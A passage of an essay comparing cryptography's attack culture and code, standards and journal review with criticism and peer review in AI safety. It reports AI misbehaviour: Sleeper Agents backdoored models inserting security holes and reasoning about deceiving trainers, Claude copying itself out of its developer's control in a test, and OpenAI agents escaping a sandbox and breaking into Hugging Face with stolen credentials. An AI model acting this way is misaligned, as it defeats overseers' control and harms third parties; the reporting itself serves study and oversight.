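SIKE, an entry in the first competition, passed NIST's early rounds. It relied on mathematical functions called isogenies, which researchers hoped would resist quantum computers. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* reports that a 2022 attack broke SIKE in an hour on a standard PC.

HAWK lost much less. It starts with a very regular lattice and publishes a scrambled description of it. Recovering the tidy description should be too hard for an attacker. This design made HAWK fast and compact, but the recovery problem was fairly new. When NIST moved HAWK into the third round, it asked for more analysis of the assumption that this problem is hard.

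Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack easier, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found one. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. The first to look at the key idea wrongly rejected it as infeasible, but a second made it work.

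*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimated how much computation the attack would take. Recovering a secret key for HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, had seemed to need 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations. The new estimate was 2¹⁰⁸, about four trillion times fewer. The attack is still impractical, since a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten million years.

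This halved the size of the lattice problem that an attacker has to solve, which is what Anthropic meant by cutting HAWK's key strength in half. To restore the original security, the designers would have had to roughly double the key size. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and with keys that large it could no longer compete with schemes NIST had already chosen.

So a scheme left NIST's competition even though nobody could yet break it at full size. This is extremely strict by the standards of most fields, but losing the scheme did little harm because eight other entries remained and the winners of the first competition were already available.

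### A critic who was wrong

A month before Anthropic's announcement, another team proposed a much more damaging attack on HAWK. If it worked, larger keys would hardly help. The attack depended on four unproved assumptions, and the team said they were not claiming a break because they hadn't tested those assumptions.

In *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, describes testing the attack on toy versions of HAWK. He programmed it with help from AI models, which took two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts. The original paper implied that doubling the size of the scheme would make the attack need about eight times as many guesses. But when Saarinen doubled the size of his toy version, a quantity closely related to the number of guesses grew about 360-fold. He published this ten days after the original paper appeared, and Cong Ling, one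 of the attackers, later accepted that an assumption had been wrong.

Saarinen had a toy version to test, so nobody needed to judge anyone's motives or tone. People arguing about a future superhuman system usually don't have one.

### Why people keep designing

Wei Dai called criticism on LessWrong a thankless job, but cryptographers can build a career on criticism. They publish successful attacks as research papers and hold a workshop just for attacks. One of the best-paper awards at CRYPTO 2026, a leading conference, went to an attack. Attacks sometimes earn money too. A research institute in the United Arab Emirates ran a contest in 2023 and 2024 that offered $10,000 for solving each of its harder puzzles. Saarinen solved five of them in 2026, too late to collect the prize money.

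It helps that a full break is easy to check. HAWK's designers supplied a weakened version for people to attack, and Anthropic's program recovered that version's secret key in a few hours on one server. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run such a program and see whether it works.

Smaller advances are harder to check. Anthropic's model also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack is hundreds of times faster than the previous best but still too impractical for anyone to run. The model found it in a week, after early runs had ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find and a researcher had insisted that it keep trying. Two people then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Effort asymmetry exists in cryptography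 too, and AI may make it worse by producing results faster than people can check them.

Cryptographers who attack schemes often design them as well. Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, gave a talk at NIST's conference in September 2025 called "Hawk: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key" (automorphisms are symmetries). The attack that ended HAWK's candidacy used methods developed by Pulles and by Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers. Unlike Elmore's gadflies, cryptographers who break a rival's scheme may later have to defend their own.

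Losing doesn't seem to hurt designers much. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that the team had gone "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency. He planned to keep working on the idea, and was glad to have time to understand it properly now that the pressure of standardisation was gone. Ducas is an established professor, and a student whose only scheme failed in the first round might feel differently. Still, HAWK was known as an interesting gamble, so the team could lose without anyone concluding that they were incompetent.

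HAWK's designers also had some warning, since Anthropic sent them the attack in June, weeks before making it public. Nobody was using HAWK, so they could admit that the attack worked without putting anyone's bank account at risk.

### Attacks on schemes already in use

Public attack before adoption doesn't find everything. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards from the first competition, which years of public review had missed. The attack is nowhere near practical. A panel of cryptographers estimated that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). But ML-KEM is already widely used, including in about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company. Most of that traffic is also protected by an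 older algorithm, so a flaw in ML-KEM alone wouldn't let today's computers read it.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, had been uneasy about these standards. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he remembers asking in 2022 why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structured lattices, which seemed less likely to have a clever solution. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Aaronson had no attack to offer, only a vague worry of the sort Wentworth defended in alignment, but the worry turned out to have some merit. NIST kept its structured lattices but also began looking for signatures that didn't need them, which seems a sensible response to a worry that nobody can yet make concrete.

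Once people rely on a scheme, publishing an attack can help criminals as well as designers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were keeping the methods secret while people moved to newer standards without these weaknesses. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who co-founded an encryption company, supports this kind of caution. But Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that slowing the research itself is different, because it wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

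### Which alignment questions are similar

Criticism works unusually well in cryptography because people agree on what counts as a break and can often attempt one with few resources. Both conditions now hold for some alignment questions.

| Question | Do people agree on what counts as failure? | Can they test it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a user get a model to give forbidden instructions? | Yes, once someone has listed what is forbidden | Yes |
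| Does a monitor catch deception in a set of transcripts? | Yes, if the labels are consistent | Yes |
| Does an AI system report what it knows when people can't check? | Mostly, in theory | Only in cases where researchers know the answer |
| Will a well-behaved model stay that way once it could overpower its developers? | Roughly | No |
| Is a research plan worth several years' work? | No | No |

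Cryptography is a good model for the first two. *A perspective on AI safety* observes that defences against jailbreaks can look convincing until an attacker adapts to them, as cryptographers would expect. Researchers who publish such a defence could release all the details along with a weakened version, as HAWK's designers did, and offer a prize for breaking it. They would then welcome harsh results, and contempt from critics would add nothing useful.

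Some theorists are trying to make more of the field work this way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Durak and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI agents that act with little supervision. Aaronson leads a group at the University of Texas that looks for uses of theoretical computer science in alignment, as he explains in *Theory and AI Alignment*.

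ELK falls in between. Its rules for a break were fairly precise, but ARC's judges still had to decide whether each imagined system was plausible, whereas a cryptographer could test an attack by running the program.

The comparison mostly fails for the last two questions. Breaking the weakened version of HAWK was informative because cryptographers can use the same mathematics to predict how much computation an attack on the full version would take. Nobody has a comparable formula for predicting the behaviour of a much more capable AI model from that of a small one. Cryptographers also state what they assume an attacker can do, such as how many messages the attacker can ask to have encrypted, while alignment researchers have to guess what a future system will be capable of. And a cryptographer who wants more safety can usually choose a longer key, which makes attacks enormously harder, but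 alignment researchers have no equivalent way to increase safety.

NIST can also tolerate rejecting a sound scheme by mistake, because it has others and can wait. An AI company that rejects a monitor may have no better one to use instead, and may not be willing to wait for one.

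## Code review, internet standards and registered reports

Unlike NIST when HAWK failed, most organisations have no spare scheme to fall back on, so they have to keep working on the same thing while people criticise it. Many software companies, the groups that write internet standards and some scientific journals require review before anything goes ahead. Authors there can't avoid criticism, but they still get a lot done.

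### How a change gets into Google's code

At Google, another engineer has to review nearly every change to the company's code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied nine million reviewed changes and found that the median change was 24 lines. Suppose an engineer edits 24 lines to fix a search box that crashes when someone types an emoji. She uploads the edit to a tool that runs automatic tests and flags badly formatted lines, so no colleague has to do those checks. Then she sends it to one reviewer.

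He leaves three comments. The box still crashes when it is empty, so she has to fix that. He can't tell what one function is for. He would also like a shorter name for a variable, but he starts that comment with "Nit", which means she can ignore it.

She fixes the crash and keeps her variable name. She also rewrites the function that confused the reviewer instead of explaining it in a reply. Google advises authors to treat a reviewer's confusion as a problem with the code, since later readers will probably be confused too. The reviewer then marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". Before she merges it, someone responsible for that part of the code must also agree that the change belongs there, and someone certified in the programming language must approve the style. According to Google, one person usually gives all three approvals, and authors can often give the last two themselves.

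Willison (2019) quotes Google's main rule for reviewers, to favour approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system", even if it isn't perfect. If the author shows that several approaches are equally good, the reviewer has to accept the author's choice. Google's standard, which *Entries for September 2025* (2025) reprints in adapted form, also contains a version of Elmore's argument that reviewers who make every change difficult discourage people from making improvements.

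Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* requires reviewers to respond within one business day. If they are too busy to do the review, they can say when they will get to it or suggest someone else. They can approve a change with small comments still open and trust the author to deal with them. They can also refuse a change just because it is too big. Google suggests 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too many.

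Sadowski and colleagues found that the whole review process took a median of less than four hours, compared with about 15 to 20 hours in earlier studies of projects at Microsoft and AMD. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

The study excluded unmerged changes, so it would miss any that engineers abandoned halfway. This probably matters little, because almost all code reviewed at Google is eventually merged. But no log records the improvements that people never attempted, just as none records unwritten alignment posts.

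The benefits of code review are harder to measure than its speed. All 44 engineers who answered a survey by Sadowski and colleagues called code review at Google valuable, but only two said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug. That may not be a failure, since the employee who introduced review at Google mainly wanted to force people to write code that others could understand.

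### When code review goes wrong

*Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,317 developers at Google. Although 87% were at least moderately satisfied with code review, 26% had a bad experience with it at least once a month. The survey didn't define a bad experience, and most were probably not quarrels. In the 210 examples of bad reviews that developers gave, the most common complaints were long delays (68) and excessive nitpicking (57), while 45 involved confrontational comments.

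Long reviews were much more likely to be unpleasant. Among authors whose reviews were in the top tenth for reviewer time, author time and number of rounds, 49% reported some kind of needless conflict or obstruction, compared with 7% of those whose reviews were in the top tenth for none of these. Difficult changes may cause both long reviews and bad feeling, but the result fits the LessWrong moderators' view that Achmiz's first comment or two on a post were usually worthwhile.

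Some developers whom Egelman and colleagues interviewed had responded to a bad review by never sending that reviewer another change, or by avoiding projects that would involve the same person. In *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) found that the pushback code authors received varied with their gender, race and age. They estimated that the excess pushback took up more than 1,000 extra hours of engineers' time a day at Google.

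The best evidence on harsh comments comes from *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion* (Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 93 people with software development experience to imagine receiving comments on their code. Everyone saw one constructive review and one destructive review, with "destructive" defined as both vague and inconsiderate. The wording came from real projects. One destructive comment was "This is seriously obtuse", and one constructive comment was that a particular safety check was unnecessary.

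| Statement about the feedback | Average for constructive | Average for destructive |
|---|---|---|
| It would help me improve the code | 1.34 | −0.47 |
| It is valid | 1.41 | 0.43 |
| It is appropriate | 1.35 | −1.25 |

*Scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).*

On average, participants thought the destructive comments were slightly more likely to be valid than not, but didn't think they would help. Women were less motivated than men to keep working with the person who wrote them. But participants only imagined their reactions, and the destructive comments differed from the constructive ones in content as well as tone, so the study can't show how people would react to the same point made politely or rudely. The constructive comment about the safety check isn't especially warm, so being specific may matter more than being nice.

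Code review can also be pleasant and still miss a serious flaw. In December 2011, a reviewer approved a change to OpenSSL, free software that many websites use for encryption. The new code didn't check the length of certain messages, so an attacker could make a server send back parts of its memory, which might contain passwords or secret keys. The flaw, later called Heartbleed, was in released versions for two years before anyone reported it. Ordinary users never triggered it, so it was the kind of rare flaw that Yudkowsky worries about.

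Google's willingness to approve imperfect changes would be reckless if every mistake were this serious. It makes more sense for ordinary code, because engineers can often undo a bad change quickly, and Google has specialist reviewers for security.

### The Linux kernel's new rules

The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, review changes by email and take longer than Google's engineers. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) notes that contributors may wait more than a week for a response at busy times. Linux developers also used to have a reputation for brutal reviews. In a 2015 review quoted by Egelman and colleagues, Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, wrote that anyone who thought a piece of code was readable, efficient and safe was "just incompetent and out to lunch". Another developer left, saying they would prefer a more respectful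 style and enough maintainers that nobody had to be so terse.

The project's rules at the time, the Code of Conflict, warned contributors to expect thorough criticism and asked everyone to be excellent to each other. In September 2018, Torvalds apologised for his personal attacks and took a break of about a month. The project replaced its rules with a code of conduct that forbids insults and personal attacks and makes maintainers responsible for enforcing it. The change didn't lower the technical standard for accepting code.

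Linux kept releasing a new version every nine or ten weeks. This is good evidence that a large project can forbid contempt and still release on schedule, but much weaker evidence that the rules improved anything, because nobody ran a comparable project under the old rules. To find out, someone would have to check whether newcomers stayed longer after 2018 and whether reviewers missed more bugs.

### Rough consensus and running code

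The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that let computers from different manufacturers exchange data. Anyone can join its discussions, and it has no members, so there is no defined group of people who could vote. In 1992 one of its leaders, Dave Clark, said that its participants rejected kings, presidents and voting, and believed in "rough consensus and running code".

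In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Pete Resnick (2014) explains that rough consensus requires a working group to address every technical objection, but not to accommodate it. Suppose someone objects that a proposed protocol is clumsy and that another would be more elegant. Others agree, but point out that they already have plenty of working code similar to the clumsy one, and that the elegant one is untested. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy, as long as the group has really considered the objection and the chair can explain why it didn't prevail. The objector can appeal the chair's decision.

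Consensus depends on whether objections have been answered, not on the number of people on each side. Suppose a hundred people want to go ahead with a protocol and five say it will congest the network. If nobody answers the five, there is no consensus. In Resnick's opposite example, five experts have already answered an objection when the objector recruits a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to repeat it. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, the chair can go ahead with five people in favour and a hundred against.

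Resnick also suggests that chairs ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" instead of "Is everyone OK with choice A?", which invites people to say that they would have preferred something else. The first wording is more likely to bring out serious problems. When the chair wants a rough sense of opinion in the room, people hum for the option they prefer, partly so that nobody mistakes the result for a vote.

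LessWrong has no equivalent of the chair. In the arguments over Achmiz's questions, a chair could have ruled that the author had answered, or that he hadn't and needed to, and either ruling would have prevented thousands of words of further debate.

Resnick's own document went through the process. In October 2013 the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF documents, asked for final comments within four weeks (IESG, *Last Call*, 2013). Ted Hardie (2013) recommended against publishing the document, but called the discussion valuable and urged Resnick to keep working on the ideas. The IESG had expected to decide within a few weeks, but it was April 2014, nearly six months after comments closed, when it approved a version two revisions newer (IESG, *Document Action*, 2014).

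Standards for important protocols take longer. The current version of TLS, which encrypts web traffic, went through 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018. Part of the delay came from testing a draft on real networks, where browser makers found that some firewalls and similar devices dropped the connections because they didn't recognise the new format. The working group changed the format to look more like the old one. Reviewers could hardly have found this problem by reading the draft.

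Resnick admits that the IETF often falls short of its principles. Some chairs treat humming as a vote. Sometimes people give up on a valid objection because they are tired of arguing. Sometimes two sides agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals, which leaves the standard with two unsolved problems instead of one. Something like this happened with video calls in web browsers. In November 2013 a working group failed to agree on which of two video formats browsers should support, partly because of patent disputes. A year later it told browsers to support both, which finally let them call one another but required their makers to implement two formats.

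### Reviewing the plan before the results exist

Scientific journals usually review a study after it is finished. By then, a reviewer who notices that the sample was too small can accept or reject the paper but can't enlarge the sample. Reviewers and editors also know the results, and they tend to find positive ones more interesting.

In a registered report, authors submit their question, methods and analysis plan for review before they collect any data, so reviewers can still ask for a larger sample or a better control group. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided that the authors follow the plan and draw reasonable conclusions. Authors can add unplanned analyses but must label them. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since offered it.

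In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis each paper tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap arose because more than half of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments, often ones that people doubted. But even among the registered reports that tested something new, the first hypothesis was supported in only half.

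To get positive results 96% of the time honestly, psychologists would have to be right about nearly every hypothesis they test and almost never miss a real effect. More likely, many negative results go unpublished, or researchers try different analyses until one gives a positive result. Committing to a plan in advance makes both harder.

This early criticism doesn't seem to make research less original. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate registered reports and similar ordinary papers. The researchers rated the registered reports much higher on rigour and about the same on novelty and creativity. But authors choose the format, and those who choose it may already be more careful.

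Authors complain most about the delay, because they can't start collecting data until the journal accepts the plan. That may take months, which a student with a year of funding left may not be able to spare. A reviewing service called Peer Community In Registered Reports tries to shorten the wait by letting authors send a short outline first, so it can book reviewers while they finish the full plan.

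Journals have also run registered reports badly. Tom Hardwicke and John Ioannidis reported in *Mapping the universe of registered reports* (2018) that journals often hadn't made the accepted plans public. The main purpose of registered reports is to let readers check whether researchers followed their plans, and readers of those papers couldn't.

### What the rules have in common

| | Code review at Google | IETF standards | Registered reports |
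|---|---|---|---|
| What critics can object to | This change, not the whole project | Technical problems with the proposal | The question and methods, and later whether the authors kept to them |
| Time limit | One business day to respond | A fixed period for final comments | Whatever the journal sets |
| What is good enough | Better code than before | No technical objection left unaddressed | A plan that could answer a worthwhile question |
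| Who decides | The reviewer and the code's owner | The chair, subject to appeal | The editor |
| What critics must provide | A fault, or a reason to prefer something else | A technical reason | A flaw in the plan that authors can fix or answer |

The time limit is the weakest of these. Only Google keeps whole reviews short, which it can do because the changes are small and reviewing them is part of everyone's job. The IETF can close a comment period on time and still take months to decide.

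Having someone who decides seems to matter more. In all three systems, an author who has answered an objection can eventually move on without the critic's permission. The person who decides also bears some of the consequences. A Google reviewer who blocks every change leaves their own team with worse code, and they may have to maintain whatever they approve. By contrast, a LessWrong commenter can ask for another clarification without risking anything they are responsible for.

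Requiring specific objections has a drawback, because a vague worry can be right. An IETF chair could easily have set aside Aaronson's unease about structured lattices, for example. People with such worries need somewhere else to raise them, such as the design reviews that Google requires for new projects before anybody writes much code.

### Peer review in AI safety

AI safety researchers use formal peer review much less than most scientists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field built its own system, in which people train, find funding and publish largely among themselves. They post papers online without review, or write for LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a delay he compared to three years in other fields.

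Safety researchers outside academia have also given reasons other than speed for not publishing in machine learning venues. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked them why they didn't, they tended to answer that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and were too busy.

Transformer argues that this costs the field good criticism. Researchers who study language have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing methods that already exist, which an outside reviewer might have told them. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which AI systems appear to deceive their developers, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the scheming papers, and that people who already fear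 rogue AI may be too quick to see it. Reviewers are also less likely to be blunt when the author is a friend, a housemate or a colleague of their main funder. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both Transformer and much of the field it was criticising.)

Ordinary peer review might not help much. Machine learning conferences rely on overworked, unpaid reviewers, and enough of them have ChatGPT write their reviews that one leading conference has publicly condemned the practice. Transformer concedes that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum host quick, detailed discussions that are rare in traditional venues, as the Alignment Forum's founders hoped. Transformer's evidence consists of interviews and examples, and it does not count the errors that reviewers would have caught. McLean's interviewees also complained of insularity, though perhaps for other reasons.

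Registered reports would suit the scheming studies well, because the main concern about these studies is that researchers find what they expect. A team could write two pages describing what it will ask the model to do, what behaviour it will count as scheming, and what an innocent explanation would predict instead. Two reviewers, at least one of them a sceptic from outside the field, would have three working days to object. Someone with no stake in the result would decide whether the team had answered their objections, and the team would publish whatever it found. Machine learning researchers tried a version of this at a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, where reviewers assessed papers before the experiments had been run.

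Hobbhahn's objection to a three-month wait doesn't apply to a three-day one. The field also has enough people to do the reviews. If McAleese's 600 technical researchers each spent 3.2 hours a week reviewing, as Google's developers did, they would have 1,920 hours in total. With two reviewers spending two hours each on a plan, they could review 480 plans a week, far more than anyone needs. Sceptical outsiders would be harder to find, since they gain little by reading a safety team's plan, and somebody would probably have to pay them. Exploratory work would also need to be exempt, because a researcher who is trying out a new model to see what it does has no plan to review.

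## Critics inside AI companies and the effect of automated research

Some AI companies already pay people to look for flaws in their safety work. In early 2024 Anthropic set up an Alignment Stress-Testing team, led by Evan Hubinger. Its members do the breaker's job from ARC's game full time. If Anthropic's alignment methods or safety tests would fail, they try to show it.

### Anthropic's stress-testing team

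In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) called his team a "second line of defense". Other staff test new models for dangerous abilities, build the safeguards and write reports on both, and his team points out possible flaws in those reports. Anthropic committed to this kind of internal review in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary promises about catastrophic risks.

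Hubinger's team gives its opinion on a model, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The team is separate from the people whose work it checks, but has the same employer.

The team also does research, mostly by deliberately building models that misbehave, much as biologists give mice a disease to study it. In its best-known project, "Sleeper Agents", researchers trained models to insert security holes into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year. The models also reasoned about how to deceive their trainers. The researchers then tried to train the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the hidden behaviour remained.

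The result shows that if a model became deceptive in this way, the standard remedy might not work. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces deceptive models, since the researchers planted the deception themselves. Hubinger hopes to use such models to test developers' claims that their safeguards would catch a dangerous model, by checking whether the safeguards catch one that is known to be dangerous. This works only if the developer hasn't adjusted its safeguards to fit that model, so the team planned to keep some of the models back.

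Hubinger has publicised awkward findings about his employer's product. In the same talk he previewed a test in which Claude often decided to copy itself out of the company's control, and more often after further training.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic has also let outsiders examine its arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review, which Hubinger co-wrote, and an external one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss.

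METR recorded a sharper disagreement the following spring. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model was too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the chance was very low.

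Five of the 16 employees had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also warned that following up only with the worried employees could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure on them.

METR wrote a second version of its review on the understanding that Anthropic would make two corrections to its report. The company would say that one person had not answered the survey, and it would add that the question was about "modest" improvements. These changes would make the report more accurate but wouldn't fix its main weakness, which was that the survey couldn't distinguish a small risk from a large one.

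METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field after months of public use. This is an uncomfortable way to confirm a safety claim, since some of the evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. NIST's candidates, by contrast, go through years of attacks before anyone is supposed to depend on them.

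Outside reviewers can learn things in private that readers of the public report can't. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of the stress-testing team's own review. Anthropic told METR that there were problems with the method of an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

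These reviews depend on the company's cooperation. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review of its survey, but it allowed publication and removed nothing. METR wants companies to be able to remove only sensitive details. A pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 came closer to this. The companies decided what private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

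According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so when Anthropic published its next big risk report in August 2026.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Internal critics are even easier to remove. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

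The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI had revealed in July. A large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that policies for the unprecedented investigation were being developed as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable, which required talking to outsiders. He said he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared and kept his managers informed.

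OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it. The department didn't, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. The letter says she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They worried that the way the company had fired them would make their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly or to work closely with outside safety groups.

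OpenAI has not publicly explained which rules each fired employee broke. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said the company had told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

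Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to do useful safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against employees it finds inconvenient. OpenAI has an anonymous line for raising concerns, and its policy distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. That distinction is clear enough for an employee reporting illegal conduct to a regulator, but much less clear for someone whose job is to help outside investigators understand how the company's models work.

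The firings could discourage criticism even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees who don't know exactly what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safer not to talk to METR at all. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Whichever account is right, this would help staff keep talking to METR without breaking the rules. So far, the evidence that colleagues have become afraid comes from the three people OpenAI dismissed, who have an obvious interest in the matter but also know many of those colleagues.

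### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks people who put safety first should leave frontier AI companies. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that each company must reach more powerful AI before a less responsible rival does.

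Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI. His letter invites people who leave to join efforts like it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

Bengio argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough. Even if he is right, their members may still be useful critics, and METR's reviews suggest that some are. Someone at Anthropic had to notice that the experiment on suspicious side tasks was faulty, and someone had to tell METR. If the employees most willing to report such problems all resign, outside reviewers may still receive documents but learn less about the flaws in them.

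Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, as he explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He believes competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. At METR he can criticise Anthropic without risking his job, but he will see its private evidence only if the company agrees.

### When AI proposes the methods

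Critics inside AI companies may soon have far more to review, because AI models have started to propose and test alignment methods themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes one such system, built at Anthropic.

Four AI agents first survey the research on one kind of misbehaviour. Five automated researchers, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the problem in parallel. Each researcher reads the survey and the results so far, picks an idea, and writes a short paper describing the method and the reasons for trying it. The system locks the paper before the method has produced any results, as a journal does with a registered report.

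A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. A second monitor checks that the code matches the paper. If both approve, the researcher trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores it. The score goes on a shared leaderboard and the researcher starts again. A run lasts up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

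Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score. A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. For each failure, they combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another counts as 30% overall, while an ordinary average would give 50%.

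| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model they also tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is reading | 79% | 2× |
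| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly for an advantage it doesn't need | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
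| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% | 2× |

For all ten failures, the methods also improved results on a test the automated researchers had not been told about. The gains carried over to the larger models in the last column. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the treated models did better than the originals in almost every case. But when the researchers improved scores on only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

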